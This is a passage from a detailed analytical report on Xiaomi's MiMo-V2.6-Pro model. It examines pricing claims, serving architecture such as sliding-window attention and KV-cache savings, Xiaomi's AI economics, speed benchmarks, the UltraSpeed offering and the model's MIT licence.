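The costs are close to the $0.13 from launch, which suggests that the Index figure wasn't peculiar to one set of tests, but Xiaomi selected these results for publicity. The FrontierCode figure also includes failures. If 45% meant that maintainers would accept 45 of every 100 changes, each acceptable change would cost $0.40, because the customer also pays for the other 55.

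### Is Pro really 20 to 60 times cheaper?

IT之家, summarising Xiaomi's launch, wrote that the V2.6 series costs 1/20 to 1/60 as much as foreign models at the same level of intelligence, but whether that is true depends on the comparison.

By token price, the claim is wrong for Grok 4.7, the foreign model with the same score, because Pro's rates are between a fifth and a seventh of Grok's. Claude Fable 5.1 charges $10 for input and $50 for output, and Pro's rates are 1/23 and 1/57 of those. These fractions match the claimed range so closely that it may be based on this comparison. But Fable 5.1 scored seven points higher on the Index, so the two models weren't at the same level.

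Pro sometimes performs about as well as competing models on individual tests. It reached 72.6% on the coding test DeepSWE v1.1 by the end of its training, according to 新智元. SpaceXAI lists 70.0% for Fable 5.1, 71.0% for Grok 4.7 and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from companies that compete on the test, and the test conditions may differ. Still, a buyer could reasonably treat all four models as equals for this kind of coding, which would make it fair to compare Pro's prices with Fable's.

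The claim fits the cost per task of Grok 4.7 at launch, where the ratio is 29. Grok 4.6 falls just short, with a ratio of 18 on version 5.

The claim doesn't hold for foreign models in general, because some American models are cheap too. In September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, which makes the 72,000-token job in the table about a quarter cheaper than on Pro. Luna cost $0.21 per task in July, only about five times DeepSeek V4 Pro's $0.04 in June, and it scored seven points higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored five points below Pro in September, cost 1.7 times as much as Pro for input and 4.3 times as much for output. A fair version would be that Pro cost about 1/30 as much per task as Grok 4.7 in September 2026.

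### Failed attempts and human checking

A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, as PitchBook points out. If each attempt costs *c* and checking the result costs *h*, the average cost of a success is

(*c* + *h*) / *p*.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.13 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $2.00 and succeeds 80% of the time. Software can check some work, such as code with a good set of tests, for almost nothing. Other work needs a human reviewer, and five minutes of their time at $60 an hour adds $5 to every attempt.

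| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.13 | $2.00 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per success, automatic check | $0.26 | $2.50 |
| Cost per success, $5 human check | $10.26 | $8.75 |

The cheap model costs much less per finished task when checks are automatic. Its success rate would have to fall to about 5% before failed attempts alone made it more expensive. If a person does the checking, the cheap model costs more, because each failure wastes five minutes of that person's time. The two models break even when a check costs about $3, or three minutes of the person's work.

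The formula treats attempts as independent, which makes cheap models look better than they are. PitchBook notes that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. In the extreme case, the cheap model solves the same 50 out of 100 jobs every time, and retries never solve the rest.

A company could then send every job to the cheap model and pass only the failures to the expensive one. If the expensive model solves 80 of the 100 jobs, including all 50 that the cheap one can do, the combination also solves 80. With automatic checks, the combination costs an average of $1.13 per job, against $2.00 for the expensive model alone. With human checks, the combination costs $8.63 and the expensive model alone costs $7.00, because someone has to check half the jobs twice when both models are used.

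Checking results narrows the relative cost gap between two models that succeed equally often, but the cheaper model stays cheaper. If Pro and Grok 4.7 both succeeded half the time and a person spent five minutes checking each result, a success would cost $10.26 with Pro and $17.48 with Grok. Grok would then cost 1.7 times as much as Pro per success, compared with 29 times as much per task before checking.

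## How can Xiaomi charge so little?

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is cheap to run for its size, and Xiaomi spends far more on AI than it could earn back from API customers at these prices. The price probably covers the cost of serving a typical request, but not of developing the model. Xiaomi does not publish MiMo's profit margin, so outsiders can only estimate it.

Most of what Xiaomi has published about its servers concerns V2.5-Pro, the version on sale when it cut prices in May. V2.6-Pro very probably runs the same way, because it has the same total number of parameters and uses the same number for each token, and Xiaomi has announced a new core architecture only for its next model, MiMo-V3 (杨, 2026, *小米Q3财报出炉*).

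### Fewer calculations per token

Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or 84 billion operations for 42 billion active parameters. Using all 1.02 trillion parameters would take about 2 trillion operations, 24 times as many. The reduction comes from using only a few of the model's experts for each token. Xiaomi's V2.5-Pro has 384 experts in each of 69 layers, and the router picks 8 per layer for each token.

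The hardware saving is smaller. If a server processes 200 customers' tokens at once and the router spreads them evenly, the tokens together use more than 98% of the experts in a layer. The chips then have to read nearly the whole model from memory, so the host needs heavy traffic to share each read among many customers.

The mixture-of-experts design makes a trillion-parameter model affordable, but it doesn't explain why Xiaomi charges less than most of its rivals, because DeepSeek's and Kimi's large models use it too.

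### Sliding-window attention

In a step called attention, each layer of a language model compares the current token with earlier ones and draws information from the relevant ones. The KV cache holds the data this step needs about earlier tokens. With full attention, a layer uses every earlier token, so the work and the cache both grow with the length of the text. With sliding-window attention, a layer uses only the most recent tokens.

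In V2.5-Pro, the sliding window is 128 tokens, about a fifth of a page. Xiaomi's model card lists 60 sliding-window layers and 10 full-attention layers, a ratio of six to one.

Suppose a contract defines "the Supplier" on page 1 and uses the term on page 100. The sliding-window layers can't reach page 1 directly, but a full-attention layer can retrieve the definition. Each layer passes its results to the next, so later layers can use the definition too.

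The architecture table also gives the numbers needed to work out the size of the cache. Each layer stores 2,560 values per token (eight sets of 192 + 128). At two bytes per value, that is 5,120 bytes. For a prompt of *n* tokens, where *n* is at least 128, the cache takes up

- 5,120 × 70*n* bytes if all 70 layers use full attention
- 5,120 × (10*n* + 60 × 128) bytes with Xiaomi's mix of layers.

| Prompt | Full attention in every layer | Xiaomi's mix | Reduction |
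|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.18 GB | 0.06 GB | 2.8 times |
| 20,000 tokens | 7.2 GB | 1.06 GB | 6.7 times |
| 300,000 tokens | 107.5 GB | 15.4 GB | 7.0 times |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 358.4 GB | 51.2 GB | 7.0 times |

Storing each value in one byte would halve the sizes but leave the last column unchanged. The 60 sliding-window layers never use more than 39 megabytes in total, which is a large share of the cache for a short prompt but negligible for a long one.

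A smaller cache lets one machine serve more people at once. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, and V2.5-Pro's weights take up about 1 terabyte. The remaining memory could hold the caches of about 12 customers with 300,000-token prompts if every layer used full attention, or more than 80 with Xiaomi's mix.

The model's accuracy falls on very long texts, though the published scores don't show whether sliding windows are the cause. On a two-part long-context test, Xiaomi reports that V2.5-Pro scored 0.92 and 0.56 at 512,000 tokens, and 0.62 and 0.37 at 1 million. The earlier V2-Pro scored zero on both parts at 1 million.

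### What Xiaomi changed before the price cut

At first, Xiaomi's servers couldn't use the smaller cache. They ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, and its caching component stored the full history for every layer, including the 60 that would never use it again. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*, Xiaomi's technical post about the work behind the price cut, describes how the company's engineers gave the two kinds of layer separate storage, so that the server could delete sliding-window data as soon as the window moved past it.

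Xiaomi said in its May announcement that this had cut the KV cache data moving between GPU memory, CPU memory and SSDs to nearly a seventh of the previous volume, and that the system could cache nearly five times as many tokens.

Deleting old sliding-window data makes it harder to reuse work between prompts that begin the same way. Suppose two customers use the same 2,000-token instructions and then ask different questions. To continue from token 2,000 for the second customer, the server needs the full-attention data for all 2,000 tokens and the sliding-window data for the last 128. If it deleted that sliding-window data as the first customer's conversation continued, it has to recompute from an earlier point where it has both kinds. Xiaomi therefore keeps extra sliding-window data at fixed positions in short and medium-length prompts. This takes up space, which may be one reason why capacity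 grew fivefold rather than sevenfold.

The smaller cache also let Xiaomi reduce expert parallelism, the practice of spreading a model's experts across many chips. In each layer, tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and back, so a wider spread means more traffic. Xiaomi had needed a wide spread to make room for the oversized cache. Once the cache shrank, Xiaomi halved the spread for input processing and gained about 40% in performance.

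Xiaomi also began to group requests by length: up to 64,000 tokens, 64,000 to 256,000, and 256,000 to 1 million. Without this grouping, short requests would run as slowly as the long ones processed alongside them, because chips that share the work have to wait for one another at every layer.

Two smaller changes also helped. Sending each request to a machine that already held its prefix raised the input each machine could process by about 30%, and turning off a conflicting operating-system setting improved performance by about 10%.

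If the gains of 40%, 30% and 10% are independent, together they double the input a machine can process, which would justify halving the price. Xiaomi cut the price of uncached input by 56.5%, so the gains could account for most of that cut, provided that Xiaomi made all these changes after setting the old price.

### Why a cache hit can cost almost nothing

Suppose a request begins with 20,000 tokens that the server has already processed. Processing them again would take about 1.7 quadrillion operations, or at least 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, at its rated peak speed. With a cache hit, the server loads 1.06 gigabytes of stored results instead. Xiaomi's storage system reached 170 gigabytes per second in a benchmark. At that speed, loading would take about 6 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the time.

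With full attention in every layer, the server would have to load 7.2 gigabytes, which would take about 42 milliseconds, or a twentieth of the processing time. These ratios are rough, because chips seldom reach their rated speed, and loading data and calculating use different parts of the machine. Still, they suggest that a cache hit costs around 1% as much as a miss, close to the 0.8% that Xiaomi charges.

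The server can also load the cache for the next layer while the chip works on the current one. Xiaomi says this reduces the delay from reading the cache to almost zero.

Between requests, Xiaomi stores the results in part of the memory and on the built-in SSDs of its GPU machines, so it needs no separate storage machines. A machine fails nearly every day, but Xiaomi keeps only one copy of each result because it can recompute any that are lost. With more room, the system can keep results for hours longer, which raises the cache hit rate.

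Long histories are an exception to the near-zero cost, because the ten full-attention layers have to compare every new token with all the cached ones. In Xiaomi's measurements, a block of 16,000 new tokens takes about eight times as long to process after a cached history of 1 million tokens, but the customer would pay only about 50% more ($0.0106 instead of $0.0070). Xiaomi's margin on such requests must be much thinner than on short ones, and it may well lose money on them. Until May, it charged higher rates for long requests, which covered part of the difference.

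### What Xiaomi gains from a low price

Xiaomi also had commercial reasons for the cut. In the May announcement, it wrote that it wanted "real, sustainable, and large-scale inference demand", meaning heavy everyday use of its models. It had just given away 100 trillion tokens in four weeks. At the new prices, that many V2.5-Pro tokens would cost about $18 million, assuming the mix of tokens that Artificial Analysis uses.

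Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026) describes Xiaomi's move to match DeepSeek's rates as threatening to restart a price war in China while companies such as OpenAI were charging more. According to the AI-generated summary on Caixin's page, Alibaba had offered half-price access to its Qwen3.7-Max model the day before, and Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, had warned in April against blind price wars before companies had sustainable businesses.

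Xiaomi's own comparison shows that DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs a smaller KV cache than V2.5-Pro, so it's even less likely that the identical prices reflect costs alone. But Xiaomi didn't follow DeepSeek's later price increase.

The cut brought in users but reduced revenue. According to the same summary, daily use of V2.5-Pro on OpenRouter rose by 111% after the announcement. Even for uncached input, which had the smallest price cut, 2.11 times the volume at 43.5% of the price brings in 8% less revenue. Revenue from output and cached input would have fallen further if the mix of tokens stayed the same.

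Use of V2.5 on OpenRouter reached 10.5 trillion tokens in one week of July, the most of any model, according to Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). At Pro's list prices and the usual token mix, those tokens would cost about $1.9 million. The total would be lower if much of the traffic went to the smaller V2.5 model, and other hosts may have received some of the money.

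Xiaomi's AI budget is far larger than that. In March its founder, Lei Jun, said AI research and capital spending would exceed 16 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) this year, according to Peng in *Xiaomi joins global AI agent race with lower-priced models*. That averages about $44 million a week. In November the finance chief, Lin Shiwei, said the spending was on track, according to 东方财富网's *小米CFO林世伟：小米AI相关收入持续增加 今年160亿元AI投入正稳健落地* (2026).

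Customers can also reach the model outside OpenRouter, but Xiaomi's accounts show a similar imbalance. Xiaomi includes MiMo's revenue in "other related businesses", which came to 1.0 billion yuan in the second quarter. Even if all of that came from MiMo, it would cover only 25% of Xiaomi's average quarterly AI spending.

Xiaomi has built MiMo into the voice assistant on its phones and is adding it to its cars and home products. It would want a good model for those products even without API customers, so selling access can be worthwhile as long as the price covers the extra cost of serving those customers. Outside developers may also make MiMo better known and write software that works with it.

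### The $2.62 million training bill

Xiaomi reports that it cost about $2.62 million to run Pro's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. Franzen writes that the run took under six days and consisted of 30 steps and about 750,000 attempts. Flash's run cost about $850,000.

At Pro's average price of $0.18 per million tokens, customers would have to use about 15 trillion tokens to generate $2.62 million in revenue. That is about a week and a half of V2.5's OpenRouter traffic in July.

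The figure excludes pretraining, the much longer stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. It covers one training run, so it also leaves out the cost of earlier versions and most of the research behind them. It is a poor guide to what Pro cost to develop, and it doesn't show whether Xiaomi can recover that cost.

It does offer a rough check on the API price. Xiaomi attributes 43.8% of the bill to generating the attempts, or about $1.15 million, which is $1.53 per attempt. Each attempt averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. At list prices, 150,000 output tokens cost $0.13, and rereading the history from the cache would add a few cents. On these figures, Xiaomi spent about ten times as much generating the tokens as it would charge a customer for them.

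This is a warning sign, but weak evidence of a subsidy. The $1.53 may include the cost of the computers on which the model runs code and uses other tools. Training also has to wait for a whole set of attempts, which can leave chips idle while the slowest attempts finish. And Xiaomi may have priced its chips at commercial rental rates, which could be well above what it pays to run its own machines.

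### Does Xiaomi sell below cost?

Other companies' prices are a better test, because anyone can run the published weights. Artificial Analysis's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Non-reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* lists average prices at three independent hosts in late October. A fourth, Doubleword, sells V2.5-Pro at $0.44 for input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.87 for output. The table uses Artificial Analysis's usual mix of tokens for every host.

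| Host of V2.5-Pro | Average price per million tokens | Compared with Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | $0.14 | 21% lower |
| Xiaomi | $0.18 | |
| Doubleword | $0.18 | about the same |
| DeepInfra | $0.25 | 42% higher |
| Zyphra | $0.51 | 2.9 times as high |

These hosts didn't pay to train the model, don't sell phones or cars that it could make more attractive, and don't have Xiaomi's reason to promote MiMo in particular. If such a host can offer V2.5-Pro for $0.14 and stay in business, $0.18 should cover Xiaomi's serving costs, especially since Xiaomi has tuned its servers for this one design. Xiaomi is therefore unlikely to be heavily subsidising ordinary requests.

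But hosts can sell at a loss too. A young company may use investors' money to win customers, and one with idle machines gains from any price above the cost of electricity. Hosts also have to compete with Xiaomi's own API. Except for cached input, Doubleword's rates are Xiaomi's rounded to the nearest cent, so they may reflect what customers could pay elsewhere rather than Doubleword's own costs. Doubleword also describes itself as mainly a batch service, with limited capacity for immediate answers.

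GMI's offer is the cheapest, but Artificial Analysis lists no speed for it. The two hosts whose speed it measured both charge more than Xiaomi. DeepInfra accepts only 65,500 tokens per request, so it avoids the long requests that cost the most to serve.

But Xiaomi's only public hint about MiMo's profitability suggests that its margin is relatively low. In August the company said that revenue from its AI models had lowered the gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of the division that also makes its cars, according to 李 in *小米电话会*. The division's gross margin was 19.2% in the second quarter, and MiMo can only have lowered it if its own margin was below that of the rest of the division.

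That could still mean a small profit. AI models brought in at most 4% of the division's revenue, so even a zero margin on them would have lowered the division's margin by only about 0.8 percentage points. The quarter also included the token giveaway, which may have counted as a cost, and only five weeks of the new prices. Xiaomi has not given a more recent figure. In November it said that API use and AI revenue had both grown in the third quarter, but gave no numbers for either (杨, 2026, *1072亿元，小米集团最新“成绩单”出炉！卢伟冰谈内存涨价，透露具身机器人聚焦三大方向*).

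Xiaomi could afford to lose money on the API for some time. Its net profit fell 68% in the third quarter but was still $581.5 million, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026). If Xiaomi handled 10.5 trillion tokens a week at Pro's average price and spent twice as much on serving them as it charged, it would lose about $24 million a quarter, or 4% of that profit.

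## How fast is it, and what does more speed cost?

The ordinary hosted version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro generates about 50 tokens per second, which is slow for a large open-weight model. UltraSpeed, the faster version, usually reaches about 500 and costs ten times as much per token. Published speeds for each version vary by a factor of two or more, so it helps to know what each tester measured.

### What the speed figures mean

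Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token. During this wait, the request travels to the server and the model processes the input. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that arrive after the first token. Total response time is the time from sending the request to receiving the last token.

A reasoning model's first token is usually part of its reasoning, which the user may never see. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore also defines a time to first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning.

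On 28 September, Artificial Analysis listed figures for Xiaomi's own API that break down as follows for a 500-token answer:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 3.45 |
| Reasoning | 42.65 |
| Answer, at 47 tokens per second | 10.66 |
| Total | 56.76 |

The reasoning time of 42.65 seconds was an estimate. At 47 tokens per second, it equals about 2,000 tokens, and the October figures in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* imply the same number for GLM-5.3 at both its lowest and highest effort settings. The 2,000 tokens were evidently a standard allowance, so these totals compare how fast open-weight models generate text without accounting for how long each one reasons.

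Closed models that hide their reasoning got no such allowance. GPT-6 Astra took between 2 seconds at low effort and 237 seconds at the highest effort to produce its first token. Pro's 50-second total in October therefore doesn't show that Pro finishes a hard question sooner than GPT-6 Astra.

Until 3 November, Artificial Analysis tested each service every three hours. Its headline speed was the median over the previous 72 hours for prompts of 10,000 tokens. It normally tests the developer's own API. It sends requests from a Google data centre in the central United States, so network distance adds to waiting times.

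The current method runs a test every six hours and averages the results from the past five days. It covers prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and agent jobs with many turns. Output speed includes the wait for the first token, and a failed request counts as zero.

These changes lower the measured speed of short replies in particular. If a service takes 3.2 seconds to start and then delivers 200 tokens at 53 per second, the old method gives 53 tokens per second and the new one gives 29. Speeds measured before and after 3 November are therefore not comparable.

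### 134 or 51 tokens per second?

Franzen's launch article, published on the evening of 21 September, California time, cites Artificial Analysis for a speed of roughly 134 tokens per second. On 22 September, Artificial Analysis listed 51.3, below the average of 67 for large open-weight models. The two figures are at most about a day apart, and the change of method came six weeks later, so it can't explain the difference.

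The later readings are close to the lower figure: 47 on 28 September and 53 on 30 October.

Server load is one possible cause. Few customers may have been using the new model when the first tests ran, and a busier server usually gives each customer fewer tokens per second. Readings for V2.5-Pro have also varied a lot. It ran at 32 tokens per second on 28 September, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* lists 48. The higher reading is 1.5 times the lower, which is still a smaller gap than the factor of 2.6 at V2.6-Pro's launch.

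The moving median could have made a change in load look more sudden than it was. A full 72-hour window holds about 24 readings, but a new model starts with very few. If the first three were near 134 and the next four near 51, the published median would have dropped from about 134 to about 51 within 12 hours. The median can't create such a gap unless the individual readings differ, so it can't be the whole explanation.

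The figure of 134 may also come from other hosts, because Artificial Analysis uses the median across them when it has no measurement from the developer's API. Or it may come from a different test, since visitors to the site could choose between three prompt lengths at the time.

The published evidence doesn't settle how fast the model is, but about 50 tokens per second is a reasonable planning figure. Three readings over more than five weeks fall between 47 and 53, and no later reading comes near 134.

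### How long an answer takes

For each of these speeds, the table gives one generation time for a 10,000-token answer and another for the 50,000 output tokens of the 50-call agent session that cost $0.11 at standard prices. Neither time includes the wait for the first token.

| Tokens per second | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 196 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 134 | 75 seconds | 6 minutes |
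| 500 | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |

The ordinary service generates 51 tokens per second, which is already much faster than most people read (about four words a second). More speed helps when the model reasons before answering, because the reader has to wait for the reasoning to finish. If a model uses 9,500 tokens to work out a 500-token answer, the user waits more than three minutes for the answer to start on the ordinary service, compared with 19 seconds at 500 tokens per second.

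The delay affects agents even more, because each step depends on the one before. Artificial Analysis now publishes an estimated time per task. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* defines this as the number of output tokens a model uses divided by its output speed, weighted as in the Intelligence Index. The estimate excludes the time tools take to run.

On 23 November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Pro at 43.7 minutes per task. Among models with a listed time, only MiMo-V2.6-Flash (51.4 minutes) and Solar Pro 4 (63.5 minutes), from the Korean company Upstage, were slower. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 37.0 minutes, even though in October it generated only 32 tokens per second, compared with Pro's 53. Pro evidently uses many more tokens per task than Kimi.

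Likewise, Flash generated slightly more tokens per second than Pro in both September and October but took longer to finish a task. Switching from Pro to Flash may therefore not save time.

By early December, Artificial Analysis listed Pro at 36.1 minutes and Flash at 61.6. If their token use hadn't changed, Pro had become about 21% faster in two weeks and Flash 17% slower. Changes this large could reverse the order of two services with similar speeds.

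### Why generation is slow

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. When a server has only one user, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second.

Pro uses 42 billion parameters per token. Stored at one byte each, as V2.5-Pro's mostly are, they take up 42 gigabytes. Nvidia's specification for the B300 chip gives a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, so a server with eight of them can read 64 terabytes per second in total. The ceiling for a single user is then

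64,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 42 gigabytes per token ≈ 1,520 tokens per second.

With eight H200 chips, which Nvidia rates at 4.8 terabytes per second each, it is about 910. Real speeds are lower because the chips don't always read at their rated speed and have to exchange results at every layer.

Long prompts lower the ceiling as well, because the model also reads the KV cache for each new token. This adds only about 1 gigabyte of reading per new token with 20,000 tokens of history, but 51 gigabytes with 1 million. The larger cache reduces the B300 server's ceiling from 1,520 to about 690 tokens per second.

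A host batches customers' requests and generates one token for each request per step, so that one read of the weights serves the whole batch.

Because different tokens use different experts, 8 of the 384 in each layer, a larger batch soon requires most of the model. The total and active parameter counts imply that about 21 billion of the 42 billion active parameters belong to experts, and every token uses the other 21 billion. If the router spreads tokens evenly among the experts, the ceilings for the B300 server are:

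| Users at once | Weights read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 GB | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| 8 | 176 GB | 360 | 2,900 |
| 32 | 511 GB | 125 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 1,005 GB | 64 | 12,700 |

With 200 users, the server produces more than eight times as many tokens as with one, so each token costs less than an eighth as much, but each user gets only about 4% of the single-user speed. Sharing a server among many users therefore makes the ordinary service both cheap and fairly slow.

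The table leaves out the KV cache, arithmetic and communication between chips, and Xiaomi may spread its service over more chips. But it shows that load could account for the two launch figures. In this simple model, a server with about 30 users would give each 130 tokens per second. The ceiling levels off at about 63 tokens per second once a batch uses every expert, and the omitted delays could explain the rest of the drop to 51.

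Artificial Analysis accounts for this trade-off in its rules for hosts. It forbids them from running the benchmark's requests in smaller batches than other customers' requests, which would make the service look faster than it is. It also repeats its tests from separate accounts to check for special treatment.

### How UltraSpeed passed 1,000 tokens per second

Xiaomi first offered UltraSpeed for V2.5-Pro in June. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second from one server with eight ordinary GPUs, and a peak of about 1,200. Xiaomi and its partner TileRT achieved this by changing the format of the weights, the way the model generates tokens and the software that runs it, while companies such as Cerebras and Groq reach similar speeds with specially designed chips.

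The new format stores the experts' weights in 4 bits each instead of 8. This reduction, called quantisation, makes the weights quicker to read but less exact, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. Xiaomi found that quantising the whole model this way harmed its reasoning and coding, so it left everything except the experts at its original precision and trained the model to work with 4-bit experts. In Xiaomi's tests, the resulting model performed about as well as the 8-bit version.

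Storing the experts in 4 bits instead of 8 only reduces the data the server reads for a single token from 42 gigabytes to about 32, because only about half the active parameters belong to experts. This raises the ceiling on speed by a third.

Speculative decoding lets the model produce several tokens per pass. A small, cheap draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once. For example, the large model may have written "The tenant must give" when the draft model proposes "two months' notice in advance":

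1. The large model processes all five proposed words in one pass and works out what it would have written at each position.
2. It agrees with "two months' notice" but would have continued with "in writing".
3. The server keeps "two months' notice in", replaces "advance" with "writing" and discards anything after that point.
4. The draft model makes a new guess from there.

One pass has produced five words instead of one. The large model can check all five in parallel, as it does when processing a prompt, because they are already written. Checking also preserves output quality, since a bad guess wastes time but doesn't end up in the answer.

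Draft models usually generate their guesses one token at a time, which takes up some of the time saved. Xiaomi uses DFlash, in which the draft model fills in a whole block of tokens in a single pass. The draft model also uses only recent tokens as context, so its computation doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

On coding tasks, the large model accepted an average of 6.30 tokens per pass, according to Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026). Code has many predictable sequences, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. With less predictable writing, the model would probably accept fewer tokens per pass and therefore run more slowly.

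In a mixture-of-experts model, checking several tokens at once takes more work than checking one, because they may need different experts. The next table shows the estimated effect on the B300 server's single-user speed ceiling, assuming drafts of eight tokens, an average of 6.3 accepted, and tokens spread evenly across the experts.

| Method | Weights read per pass | Ceiling, tokens per second |
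|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, no draft | 42 GB | 1,520 |
| 4-bit experts, no draft | 32 GB | 2,030 |
| 8-bit weights, with draft | 176 GB | 2,290 |
| 4-bit experts, with draft | 99 GB | 4,090 |

Drafting and the 4-bit format work better together than separately, because checking a draft requires many more experts and the 4-bit format makes the experts' weights smaller.

Even the first ceiling is above 1,000 tokens per second, so reading the weights wasn't the only obstacle to reaching that speed. At 1,000 tokens per second with no draft, the server would have about 14 microseconds for each of the model's 70 layers. Starting a new operation on a chip can take several microseconds, and each layer consists of many operations. With 6.3 tokens per pass, the server would have 90 microseconds per layer at the same speed.

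TileRT's software reduces the remaining delays. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, the software keeps one program running on the chips instead of starting each operation separately, and fetches the next data during the current calculation.

The speed figures come from Xiaomi, and Gizchina noted in June that nobody had published an independent check. *MiMo V2.5 Pro UltraSpeed*, a listing by Vercel, which resells access to models, gives a range of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens per second. That range is a better guide than the peak of 1,200, though it may also come from Xiaomi.

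Capacity was scarce. Xiaomi planned a two-week trial starting on 9 June, gave priority to companies and professional developers, and limited chat sessions to 30 minutes. It had received more than 66,000 applications by 23 June and extended the trial without setting an end date, according to a Xiaomi notice (2026).

### What V2.6 UltraSpeed offers

Reports on the V2.6 version disagree about its speed, its price and whether it uses quantisation.

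Franzen reports Xiaomi's claim that UltraSpeed is up to 20 times as fast as ordinary Pro, while 新智元 gives up to 10 times, with 500 tokens per second in normal use and a peak of 1,000. Ordinary Pro runs at about 50 tokens per second, so the claims differ mostly in whether they use UltraSpeed's peak speed (20 times) or its normal speed (10 times). For customers, 500 tokens per second is the better figure for planning. If ordinary Pro ever did run at 134 tokens per second, UltraSpeed's normal speed would be less than four times that.

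Xiaomi charges ten times the standard rates for higher speed, or $4.35 for uncached input and $8.70 for output, according to its price list of 18 November. That list is official and newer than 新智元's launch report, which gave three times the standard rate. Three times was also the trial price in June, so Xiaomi may have kept that price at launch and raised it later, or 新智元 may have repeated the old terms.

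A rough calculation suggests why triple rates might be too low. A customer who received 500 tokens per second for an hour would pay $4.70 for output at triple rates and $15.66 at the current ones. If a server with eight chips cost $24 an hour to run, Xiaomi would need more than five such customers to cover that at the lower price, and two at the higher one. Input charges would reduce the number of customers needed in both cases.

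新智元 also writes that V2.6 UltraSpeed isn't quantised, so the extra speed doesn't make the model less capable. "Not quantised" could mean only that UltraSpeed uses the same weights as ordinary V2.6-Pro, with no further compression. Those weights may already include 4-bit experts, which the V2.5 version of UltraSpeed also relied on. That would explain why Hugging Face counts only 524 billion entries in V2.6-Pro's files.

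That reading is plausible but unconfirmed. A company that depends on small differences in quality should run some of its own tasks on both versions before switching.

UltraSpeed now appears on the regular pay-as-you-go price list, which doesn't mention the application process from June.

### When UltraSpeed is worth the money

UltraSpeed makes sense when somebody is waiting and the work can't be split up. A 10,000-token answer costs about $0.009 in output on ordinary Pro and $0.087 on UltraSpeed. At 500 tokens per second, UltraSpeed saves 176 seconds for the extra 8 cents, or $1.60 per hour of waiting avoided. That is far less than the cost of a programmer's time if they would otherwise sit idle.

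The agent session costs $1.07 on UltraSpeed instead of $0.11 and finishes almost 15 minutes sooner, which works out to about $4 extra per hour saved. The whole session would speed up by less than ten times, because faster generation doesn't shorten the time calls take to start or tools take to run. If each of the 50 calls took 3 seconds to start and its tools ran for another 10 seconds, the session would take 27 minutes on ordinary Pro and 12.5 minutes on UltraSpeed. If an agent spends most of its time running tests, it makes sense to speed up the tests first.

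Caching mistakes are also ten times as expensive. The same session with no cache hits would cost $15.40 on UltraSpeed.

UltraSpeed is a poor choice for jobs that can run in parallel. Ten simultaneous requests to ordinary Pro produce about 500 tokens per second in total, at a tenth of UltraSpeed's price per token. Separate attempts at a problem are easy to run this way, so ordinary Pro also suits the use Xiaomi suggests for the extra speed, which is to explore dozens of lines of reasoning at once and pick the best. Work that can wait overnight is cheaper still through the Batch API, where an output token costs a twentieth as much as on UltraSpeed.

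Xiaomi also suggests using UltraSpeed for trading signals "within milliseconds" and fraud checks within hundreds of milliseconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take two seconds. A fraud check with a 300-millisecond limit would allow at most about 300 tokens, even if the first arrived immediately. UltraSpeed could suit these uses only with very little reasoning and a much shorter initial wait than the 3 seconds measured on the ordinary API.

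DeepSeek's October update of V4.1 Flash is a cheaper option than UltraSpeed for buyers who want a moderate increase in speed. It generated 176 tokens per second on 30 October, more than three times as fast as Pro, and scored two points higher on the Intelligence Index. In November it took 14.0 minutes per task, compared with 43.7 for Pro. At September's peak rates, its output cost $1.20 per million tokens, about a seventh of UltraSpeed's price.

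## What does the MIT licence permit, and what does it leave out?

The MIT licence lets anyone run, change, share and sell MiMo-V2.6-Pro without paying Xiaomi or asking permission. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the copyright notice and the licence text. Programmers have used this licence for ordinary software since the 1980s. It has no terms on training data, harmful uses or several other issues that matter more for AI models than for most programs.

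### The licence clause by clause

The licence grants permission, free of charge, to "any person obtaining a copy" of the software and its documentation, and lists eight rights.

| Right | Example with a language model |
|---|---|
| Use | Running the model for any purpose, including paid work |
| Copy | Putting the files on 20 servers |
| Modify | Fine-tuning (training the model further on one's own examples) or compressing the weights |
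| Merge | Combining the weights with those of a compatible model |
| Publish and distribute | Posting the files online or handing them to a client |
| Sublicense | Passing on the rights under one's own terms |
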